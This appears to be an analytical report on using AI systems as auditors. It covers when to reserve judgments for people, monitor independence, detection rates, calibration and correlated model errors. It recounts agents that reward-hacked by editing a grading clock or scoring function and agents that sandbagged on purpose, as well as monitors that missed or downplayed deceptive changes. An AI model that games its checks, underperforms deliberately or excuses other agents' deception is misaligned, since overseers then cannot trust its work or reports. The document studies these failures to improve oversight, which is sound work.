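Suppose the company in the payments case starts letting a software agent give the second approval, using a manager's login. The AI auditor can read every log correctly and still not know whether a second manager has approved those payments, because whoever wrote the rule did not foresee the case. Any answer will apply to every later payment the agent approves, so by choosing one the auditor would in effect be writing part of the rule.

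Li and colleagues defend a general version of this claim. They use "anchor" for a point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter an autonomous system. They think a designer should first ask what information a judgment needs and whether the system's own record contains it, then who checks and how often, and finally who may revise the goal. They are willing to automate most of the checking. Once people have reviewed the specification, tasks such as reconciling settlements may need almost no human checks while they run. But they consider the authority of people or institutions to set and revise the purposes and standards "ineliminable".

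Their case rests partly on a formal result about evidence. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. More monitors reading the same record do not help. The three forged signatures in the payments case pose this problem if the forms look exactly as they would with genuine signatures.

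The result is sound, but it supports gathering better evidence rather than using human judges. Exposing a forgery requires checking a source outside the form, such as the manager's calendar or the access log, and a program can often do that. A person who sees only the form can't detect the forgery any better than the AI can. The argument for human judges rests on a different premise, that these systems serve human purposes and so their authority must trace back to people.

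That premise would still allow people to authorise an AI to revise the criteria, since its authority would trace back to them. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring people to keep the power of revision, but their formal results do not establish that requirement. A practical reason to insist on it in an audit is that an auditor that can change the criteria can make any auditee pass, and nobody can then use those criteria to show that the auditor was wrong. The AI can propose a new reading of the criteria, but a person should approve it before it takes effect.

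Applying any rule involves some interpretation, so the designer also needs to say where reinterpretation begins. One workable test is whether a second competent auditor, given the same evidence and the written rule, would reach the same verdict only if the rule had an extra sentence. If so, the AI should hand the judgment back, and the person who decides it should add that sentence to the rule.

### The AI is not independent of the auditee

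An AI auditor can have high overall accuracy and still be biased in only the cases where its independence matters. Suppose an AI developer hires a reviewer to examine the logs of its newest model, and the reviewer's tool runs on an older model from the same developer. If the tool was tested on 1,000 logs, wrongly passed all 10 that came from that developer's products, and judged the rest correctly, it would still be 99% accurate.

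Standards already deal with this problem among people. If a certifier is linked to a separate company that makes the product, ISO/IEC 17065 bars that company's staff from the review and the decision. European Accreditation concluded from this that a certifier's clients cannot sit on the committee that decides. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, prohibits them from consulting on such systems, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). These clauses do not address cases where the certifier's tool and the auditee's product have the same developer. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 comes closer by requiring a body that uses AI to document how it manages the resulting risks to impartiality.

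An AI auditor may be more independent than the people it replaces. It has no salary or career, whereas the auditee usually pays a human auditor's firm. But the AI's developer chose how to train it and can change it later. If the AI audits a newer model that learned from similar data, it may also treat that model's faults as normal behaviour.

For many judgments, another developer's model will be a better choice than a person, but it may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across language models. One of the developer's own employees would be no more independent than the tool, so the judgment has to go to a person without ties to the developer. That person needs access to the original logs, because a summary written by the tool could carry its bias into the review.

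### If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person

All five grounds face the same challenge. Suppose an audit contains 1,000 judgments whose answers can be established later. The AI gets 20 wrong, and a person working alone gets 50. Reserving these judgments for people would then cause 30 more errors, and investors or patients would bear the consequences.

Letting the person review the AI's verdicts does not necessarily recover the loss. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

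*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewer has to be more careful to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 verdicts, a reviewer who corrects half of them removes 10, but wrongly changing just over 1% of the 980 correct verdicts would add 10 back. If the AI makes only 2 errors, the same reviewer removes 1, and wrongly changing about one correct verdict in a thousand would cancel the benefit.

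Li and colleagues cite evidence of this danger. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. That average covers many tasks and cannot predict the result of a particular audit. It is still evidence against assuming that a human check can only help, as Li and colleagues do in their own calculation. In their illustration, an AI takes 100 steps, each with at least a 95% chance of being right, and a check follows every 13 steps. If each check repairs 99% of faulty work, the risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. This assumes that checks never spoil good work. If they spoiled 1% of it, the limit would rise to 7.7%.

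Accuracy is therefore enough reason to let an AI make a judgment that has a right answer, if the only reason to reserve it for people is that they have always made it. Checking a thousand forms for a second signature is one example.

Greater accuracy is not a reason to let the AI choose the acceptable risk or revise the criteria, since neither task has an answer key on which it could score higher. Some philosophers would say that such questions still have better and worse answers, and that a sufficiently wise AI might find them. Even if they are right, the people affected would need some way to recognise that wisdom and agree to be bound by it, which greater accuracy on factual questions would not provide. Li and colleagues leave the legitimacy of the standard outside their framework and say that society has to judge it.

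The legal reason for reserving a decision to people lasts as long as the law does, but its justification would weaken if an AI made clearly fewer mistakes in certification. Keeping the decision with people would then mean more injured patients, and lawmakers would have reason to change the rule. Until they did, a certifier would still have to follow it, but could reduce the harm by giving the AI as much of the factual work as the rule permits and leaving the signatory a short list of real decisions.

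As AI improves, expert disagreement weakens the most as a reason to hand judgments back to people. Better AI may find the evidence that settles a dispute or show that one method predicts sale prices more accurately, which would leave only disputes over values. An AI's lack of independence remains a reason however much models improve, but it stops applying as soon as the reviewer switches to a tool with no relevant ties to the auditee.

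### Reserving only one direction

A designer can reduce the burden of reserving judgments for people by reserving only one of the two possible verdicts. Nowak adopts such a rule for aid, under which the system may put households in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. Nowak justifies the rule by arguing that technology can change work quickly where an error means a wasted trip, but should change it slowly where an error means a person loses their aid.

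The right direction depends on which mistake does more harm and how easily someone can undo it.

| Audit | What the AI may do alone | What only a person may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of software agents' logs | Suspend an agent | Let it resume | A pause is easy to reverse, and the harm may come faster than a person can respond |
| Employees' expense claims | Clear a claim | Accuse an employee | A false accusation does more damage than a missed £30 claim |
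| Technical file for a medical device | Return a file with missing documents | Grant or refuse the certificate | A returned file costs days, while the rules reserve the decision in both directions |

People have far more to examine if the AI may only report faults than if it may only clear payments. In the payments case, suppose again that all 100 payments the AI handed back were harmless. It then reported 32 payments as unapproved, 17 of them correctly, and passed 868, including the 3 forgeries. If the AI may only clear payments, people have to examine the 32 it reported and the 100 it handed back, 132 in total, and the 3 forgeries get through. If it may only report faults, people have to examine the 868 it passed and the 100 it handed back, 968 in total, and the company receives 15 false alarms that nobody has checked.

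Letting an AI flag cases but not clear them therefore suits audits with few cases or with faults serious enough to justify reading nearly everything. In a large audit, a person can examine a random sample and take responsibility for clearing the whole group. This takes much less work but is a much weaker check. A sample of 100 from the 868 payments would have only about a 31% chance of including any of the 3 forgeries, and the person would still have to recognise it.

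A one-sided rule can also fail when everyone follows it. Nowak's system fits its queue to a budget, so a household too far down may receive nothing even though nobody rejected it. Nowak cites an earlier programme in Togo that ranked households by their phone data and, in its rural evaluation, missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. An audit has a similar gap if the AI flags 300 payments and the team has time to review only 200, because the last 100 pass by default. The designer has to decide in advance what happens to cases nobody reaches. The team could extend the deadline, or a named person could accept the unread cases and say so in the audit report.

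## Testing which judgments the AI gets wrong

If no rule already reserves a judgment for people, the designer needs to know how often the AI auditor gets it wrong before writing a rule for handing it back. This requires testing rather than intuition, because the error rate changes quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find errors in policy research. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July, eighteen months after the first result, one model found 99%.

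### Measuring each type of judgment separately

Suppose an AI auditor makes 1,000 judgments about technical files. In 900 of them it decides whether a required document is present, and it gets 9 wrong. In the other 100 it decides whether a test report supports the maker's claim, and it gets 31 wrong. Its overall accuracy of 96% obscures the difference between its 1% error rate in checking for documents and its 31% error rate in checking claims.

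To get separate figures for each type of judgment, the designer starts from the list made when dividing up the audit. For each type, the designer collects cases with known answers and runs the AI on them with the same model, instructions and tools it will have in the real audit. The designer then counts false alarms, missed faults and cases where the AI gave no verdict, separating refusals from cases where the evidence was too thin.

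Past audits supply some cases with known answers, but only for faults that somebody eventually found. A designer can also plant errors in sound documents, which makes the answer certain, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. For everything else, experts have to examine the cases, and they should record their answers before they see the AI's. At least two experts should examine some of the same cases, because if they disagree about a type of judgment, the designer has no established answers to check the AI's against.

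The answer key also has to classify the faults. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a codebook of the errors that research can contain and scored the AI reviewers against it. An audit team needs a similar codebook because, to decide what to hand back, it has to know which kinds of fault the AI misses, not just how many.

A test needs many faults to be informative. If an AI catches all 30 faults in a test, it could still be missing almost 10% of such faults in general, and it would have to catch about 300 without a miss to lower that limit to 1%. (Both limits are at 95% confidence.) If 2% of payments are faulty, a random sample would need 15,000 payments to contain 300 faults. Testers therefore usually add faulty cases, which makes faults far more common in the test than in the real audit.

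For some judgments, there is no known correct answer to test an AI auditor against. An AI agent that gives a wrong answer may have made a mistake or may be deceiving its user. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on detecting misconduct by AI agents, points out that the log alone may not show which. Intent depends on the agent as well as on what it did. A designer can test whether the auditor notices that an agent edited the program that grades it, because people can check the log for the edit. Testing whether the auditor correctly identifies the agent's motive is much harder.

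### Detecting misconduct in AI agents' logs

METR had started using language models to look for misconduct in its tests of AI agents, but it had no logs already labeled for misconduct to check them against. *MALT* (2025) describes the set of 10,919 labeled logs that METR built, which come from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Two kinds of misconduct matter most. In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a good score by cheating, for example by ignoring a restriction in its instructions. In *sandbagging*, it deliberately performs worse than it can.

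METR tested its AI reviewers only on the 2,690 logs that people had reviewed. Each AI reviewer read a log in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR compared the reviewers at a setting where they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs, about as many false alarms as its staff thought they could handle. At that setting, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

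When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, the reviewers became meaningfully worse at spotting sandbagging but hardly worse at spotting reward hacking, although METR had few examples of reward hacking with visible reasoning. Cheating usually leaves a trace in the agent's code, but when an agent fails on purpose, its code may look like the work of a weaker programmer, and only its reasoning may reveal the intent. An error rate therefore applies only to the evidence the AI had in the test, and an auditee can make a good reviewer much worse by withholding its agents' reasoning.

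Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one, an agent assigned to make a program run faster changed the clock that the grading software used, so that the program seemed to finish in a thousandth of the time. The agent called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the log a suspicion score of 0 and said that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A team that read only this explanation would have had no reason to open the log.

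A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of METR's original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. Every model caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that it would always pass.

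Better models seem to have nearly solved one of these tasks but barely improved at the other, perhaps because some sandbagging leaves too little evidence in the log for any reader to find. If so, the team would gain more from comparing an agent's performance across many tasks, which METR suggests, than from buying a stronger reviewer.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect that different wording would have got the models to comply, but they kept close to METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable. The refusals show why a designer should test the exact instructions the AI will receive in the audit. Because both models refused, these detection rates don't show how well either would do the work.

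The detection rates are probably somewhat too high. METR found much of its reward hacking by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, so the set may lack cheating that nobody noticed. The set has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a measured rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 92%. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed a model to underperform and had another model edit the instruction out of the recorded reasoning. METR warns that such staged cases are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

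### Why most alarms can be false

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most of an audit's flags false when the base rate of misconduct is low. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 logs (1%) contain misconduct, and an AI detects 95% of it. The AI flags 950 of the bad logs and misses 50. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 innocent logs, or 4,950. The team receives 5,900 flags, and only 16% of them are real. If each flag takes a person ten minutes to check, one person will need about 25 working weeks to check them all.

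The same AI looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of the 100,000 logs with misconduct | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

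This is why a designer can't assume that the share of correct flags in a test will hold in a real audit. About 62% of the logs that people reviewed for MALT contain some kind of misconduct or other notable behaviour. If 62% of the logs in a test were bad, 97% of this AI's flags would be right. The designer should instead combine the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate with the real audit's base rate. The detection and false-alarm rates may also change if the real cases are harder.

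A stricter setting would cut false flags, but the AI would miss more of the misconduct. At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half the flags to be real. METR saw significant room for improvement when a team can accept very few false alarms.

An AI whose flags are mostly false can still be good at clearing logs. In the example, it leaves 94,100 logs unflagged, and 50 of them are bad, or about one in 1,900. That might be good enough for the AI to clear logs alone, if a person has decided that missing 50 cases is acceptable, but its flags are wrong far too often for it to accuse anyone alone.

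Hall and Thompson consider the models they tested unsuitable where a team must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The team can make this estimate by subtracting the false alarms it expects. In the example, the AI flags 5.9% of all logs, so the estimated base rate is (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), or 1%. If the false-alarm rate on these logs were actually 5.5%, the estimate would be only about 0.45%. For rare faults, the method therefore works only if the team knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. It is safer for people to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged logs.

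### Working out what happened

Reviewers in the MALT tests knew what they were looking for. Investigators have a harder task because they must work out what happened and which parts matter. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face case. They had six days to get through about 1,300 transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed their own sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and the investigators could use up to 400 million tokens a minute at the peak.

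The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of which was hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but transcript excerpts meant little without a lot of context. They had to rely substantially on the agents, including for some episodes in their report whose transcripts they had not read deeply enough to verify the agents' accounts.

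Some of the agents' mistakes were factual. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI that sorted messages by topic confused two related categories so often that the investigators merged them.

A more serious problem was that the analysis agents judged character poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had disguised a harmful code change with an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first account may have *overstated* the concern, because other agents had approved the change. Anyone who treated this second opinion as an independent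 check would have ended up further from the truth.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

They did better on narrow questions where they could check the AI's work against something outside it. To find out how complete their transcripts were, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that wrote them. The transcripts lacked the times of individual actions, so they reconstructed these times and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

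Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, so the alternative to an unreliable review was to leave most of the transcripts unread. Their account shows what kinds of mistake to look for, but not how common they are, because nobody had a list of right answers.

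*How good are slop vestigators*, a test from September 2026, gave twelve models up to two hours to write a report of about 3,000 words on what had happened on a message board that AI agents had set up on a German wiki. The models worked from the board's records, which human researchers had already investigated. The testers took 38 findings from the researchers' report, all of which a reader could have made from the records. A model's score depended mainly on how many of these findings its report covered and partly on how well its summary conveyed the story.

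The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, although a weaker model took over in some of its runs after it declined to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 48.6% with two hours, up from 29% with ten minutes. A half-covered finding earned nothing, so these scores do not mean that the models found half of the findings. The short word limit also lowered the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing what to report. When the testers allowed it 5,000 words, its coverage rose by 6 percentage points, more than any other model's, so it had evidently found facts that it left out under the shorter limit.

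The testers expect that models would do well if given a list of claims and asked whether each was true, but they did not try this. If they are right, it would make sense for people to decide which questions matter and for the AI to search for the answers.

The test also shows how to look for bias towards a developer. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki belonged to an AI company. When the testers swapped the names in the records so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's, OpenAI's models still tended not to name a company. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so this tendency was probably not bias towards OpenAI. An audit team can run the same check by replacing the auditee's name and seeing whether the verdicts change, but a model might still recognise its developer's products by their writing style.

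The marking is one weakness of the test. Another AI, Claude Fable 5.1, graded the coverage of findings, and its marks were within a tenth of a point of the testers' own in 26 of 30 cases. The testers had seen its marks before they decided on theirs, so the true agreement may be lower.

An AI can also go wrong by searching in the wrong place. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes using AI agents to find transcripts of tests in which its models had unintended internet access. The agents missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 481,000 false flags.

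A test that supplies a fixed set of documents can't show whether the AI would collect the right ones itself. The designer has to test that separately, for example by placing a few relevant files where a careless search would miss them.

### Auditing a company's accounts

KPMG's trial is the closest of these cases to an ordinary financial audit. Umesh reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants spent four months building and running the system. Its agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Burnet said that in several areas the agents went "so much deeper" than the human team and asked "better questions". One likely reason is that they could test all the data instead of a sample, an advantage Burnet mentions in Ingham's article.

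Staff directed the agents, supplied data from previous audits, reviewed the agents' work and signed off on the results, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). The trial therefore tested agents under close supervision, and agents working alone might have done worse.

A designer can't use Burnet's statement that the agents' work matched the normal audit "in most cases" to decide which judgments to hand back, because the press accounts leave out how often the two audits differed and on which judgments. The agents might have matched the human team on nearly every invoice but on only half of the difficult estimates. They also had information from earlier audits, so they could have matched the human team by repeating last year's conclusion where the answer rarely changes.

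The agents' apparent strengths are hard to score too. If an agent raises a problem that the human team did not, it may have found a real fault or raised a false alarm, and comparing its work with the human audit won't show which. KPMG could learn much more from its planned trials if an auditor from neither team decided each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agents. That auditor should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, in case both sides made the same mistake. The firm could then publish the results by type of judgment.

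Daily Pioneer reports that KPMG's system logs every interaction with a timestamp, so the firm already has raw data for testing which judgments the AI gets wrong. The same logs would help a partner satisfy the FRC, whose regulatory director, Mark Babington, said that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what a machine produces. PwC has also run full AI audits in parallel with human ones, so the two firms could compare error rates.

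### Reviewing a safety argument

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim, such as "this pump will not give a patient too much of a drug", into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer has to check that every claim has evidence and that the evidence concerns the current version of the pump. The reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the argument has overlooked a danger.

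A designer can test an AI on each of these judgments by planting flaws. Experts make damaged copies of arguments they consider sound. In one copy they delete a test report, and in another they substitute results from an older pump. A third copy might claim that the pump is safe at 40°C but cite a test at 20°C. In a fourth, they remove everything about battery failure and renumber the claims to hide the gap. The AI reviews the copies, and the designer records how often it finds each kind of flaw. The AI must also review the originals, because an AI that criticised every argument would find every planted flaw.

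The 99% that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured is encouraging for this kind of work, since a research paper is also an argument from evidence. But it comes from the part of their benchmark where each paper has one error, and a weak safety argument may have a dozen. They measured how many of the reported errors were genuine only for an older model, so their results don't show how many false alarms came with the 99%. A codebook also contains only the kinds of error that somebody thought to list, so an AI could score 99% on it and still overlook the missing section on battery failure.

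### Where the errors fall

The AI did best when someone had specified the fault in advance and the evidence for it was in the material the AI read, as with reward hacking and known kinds of research error. It did worse when it had to choose which findings mattered, notice that material was missing, or decide whether an agent was being honest. People also found the AI's work hardest to check on these three judgments.

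This pattern doesn't justify giving AI all the routine work and leaving the rest to people. One of KPMG's agents failed at comparing regulations with a company's documents, which sounds routine. Burnet thought the agents were sometimes better than her staff at asking a company good questions, even though that sounds like a matter of experience. AI will also badly miss some faults of a kind it usually catches, as o4-mini did when it overlooked a tampered clock that any programmer would have noticed. To have the AI hand back those cases, a designer needs to know whether its confidence drops when it is about to be wrong.

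Most of these few studies concern the logs of AI agents, which are unlike ledgers or medical files, and the one trial on a company's accounts has no published error rates. No study tested the same AI on all of these judgments and scored them in the same way, so the figures of 80% for sandbagging and 51.5% for an investigation are not comparable. Several of the results may already be out of date, and they are most likely to understate what the newest models can do on well-specified tasks.

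The pattern is still useful for planning a test. A designer with time to prepare 500 cases could use 100 to test the matching of documents and figures, where one clear failure is usually easy to diagnose, and 400 to test judgments about omissions, priorities and honesty. Like a statistical gate, the test needs repeating after any material change in the AI or in the auditee's records.

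## Whether the AI knows when it is likely to be wrong

An AI auditor's confidence can show which judgments to hand back only if it is lower when the verdict is wrong. But o4-mini's confidence was not low when it cleared the agent that had tampered with a clock, so a rule that sent low-confidence verdicts to a person would have let that log through. A designer who wants to use confidence to decide which judgments to hand back has to test whether it is lower for wrong verdicts, as well as whether the verdicts are correct.

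### Calibration and ranking

An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test this, an AI auditor could make 1,000 judgments and state its confidence in each, and experts could then establish the right answers.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right verdicts | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
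| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The stated and actual figures agree in every row, so the calibration is perfect. The confidence also helps the team choose which judgments to hand back to people. If people take over the 200 judgments in the 70% and 60% rows, which contain 65 of the 100 errors, the selective risk (the error rate among the judgments left to the AI) falls from 10% to about 4.4%.

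Suppose another AI gives the same 1,000 verdicts but states a confidence of 90% every time. It is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect too. But the team can't tell doubtful verdicts from safe ones, so it can only pick 200 at random. Those would contain about 20 errors, and the selective risk would stay at 10%.

The AI that always states 90% cannot *rank* its verdicts, meaning it cannot give likely errors lower confidence than likely successes. Researchers usually measure ranking with a score called AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The score is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AI in the table scores 0.83, and the one that always states 90% scores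 0.5.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system can push this error towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. A supplier that advertises a low calibration error has therefore not shown that its product can pick out its own mistakes.

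Overconfidence is easier to repair than poor ranking. If the AI in the table had stated 99.9%, 99%, 98% and 97% for the four groups, the team could measure each group's true accuracy and replace the stated figure with it. The order of the verdicts would not change. For the same reason, no rescaling that preserves the order can improve a ranking, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes.

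A good ranking score can mislead if it combines several types of judgment. The AI in our example got 9 of 900 document checks wrong and 31 of 100 checks of the maker's claims. If it states 99% confidence for every document check and 69% for every claim, it is perfectly calibrated and its ranking score is 0.85. But its confidence only reflects the error rates the designer had already measured. Because it is the same for all 100 claims, it can't show which 31 the AI got wrong. Designers should therefore calculate the ranking score separately for each type of judgment.

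A model that imperfectly ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right must withhold some correct answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published ranking scores for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and a ranking score of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gave to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. In an audit of 1,000 judgments, it would decide only about 380 itself. At a score of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share fell below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or above. The published scores come from older models, many of them answering from memory, whereas an auditor has documents to read. The exact percentages may therefore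 differ for an auditor, but it will still have to withhold some correct answers to reduce its errors.

### Five ways to obtain a confidence figure

A language model calculates a probability for each word or word fragment it might write next, and software can read off how probable the model's answer was. This probability reflects wording as well as confidence in the verdict, since a model may split its probability between words with the same meaning, such as "approved" and "authorised". A common variant shows the model a proposed verdict, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". This takes one short extra step and works only if the developer gives access to the probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, withheld the answers with the lowest confidence scores. Of the withheld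 answers, 59% were wrong when the scores were plain answer probabilities, compared with 85% when the scores were based on repeated sampling.

An even simpler method is to ask a model how confident it is. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) prompts a model to guess whether an agent completed its task and to give the probability that the guess is right. This works with any model and takes little compute, but the probabilities tend to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success for 77% of finished tasks when only 22% had succeeded. Telling agents to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, though they remained overconfident. Models were also overconfident when asked before starting work. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated how many coding tasks it would solve.

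A team can also run the AI several times on the same judgment and see how often it reaches the same verdict. If the answers are free text, software first groups those that mean the same thing. Each extra run costs as much as the first, which matters when the AI has to read a 900-page file. Verdicts can also agree because the AI misreads a clause the same way every time.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between runs. They used three mid-sized open models and 17 sets of questions. The ranking scores were:

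| Method | Mathematics | Science | Humanities | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| Agreement between eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Both combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |

In each of the three broad fields, two runs with both signals combined beat eight runs with either one alone. Law was an exception, because the models' stated confidence was little better than chance and even eight runs with both signals reached only 0.681. A single stated confidence figure scored 0.792 on business questions, which Del and colleagues also count among the humanities. An AI auditor's confidence may therefore be useful for questions about the accounts but nearly useless for questions about the contracts behind them.

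A fourth option is a separate predictor, a smaller component that learns from graded answers to estimate whether the AI's verdict is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained one on 8,000 graded answers from Qwen3-14B. On new questions of the same kind, it let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own probabilities, yet the error rate among those answers was lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%. Some predictors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works, so they need access to the model itself. All of them need cases with known answers, and they need refitting when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to be more accurate often weakened its own confidence signals, but that a refitted predictor remained about as good at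 picking out errors.

The fifth method puts the same judgment to several different models and treats their agreement as confidence. This requires running every model, and agreement is weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it seems.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Three auditors that each had a 10% chance of missing a fault would all miss it only once in 1,000 times if their errors were independent, but language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different developers.

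Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A team that replaces a weak second model with a strong one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence between the two models' mistakes.

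Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

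*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

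Kohli deliberately included sentences on which human readers disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But when the same models had to choose the better of two replies, a task with fixed answers, the panel was still worth only about two independent votes. These models are no longer the newest, but Kim's and Goel's findings give no reason to expect stronger models to be more independent.

Disagreement among AI judges is more informative than agreement. When at least one of Kohli's judges dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Handing back all of those cases would have given people a heavy workload, 681 of the 1,000 pairs, but it would have included about 251 of the 280 errors. The other 29 or so errors, on which every judge agreed, would have gone unreviewed. In an audit, these could be the faults that models habitually excuse, as when two analysis agents in the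 Hugging Face investigation both played down a deceptive code change.

### When the AI itself decides to abstain

A team can tell the AI to say when it cannot reach a verdict, instead of asking it for a confidence figure. The AI then has to recognise when evidence is missing or contradictory. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 20 models, using 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others were mathematics and science problems with the facts needed to solve them removed. The benchmark scored each model on the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

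Training models to reason made them worse at judging when to abstain. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally did not improve their abstention, and often made it worse. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. An audit team that keeps only the final verdict would miss that doubt.

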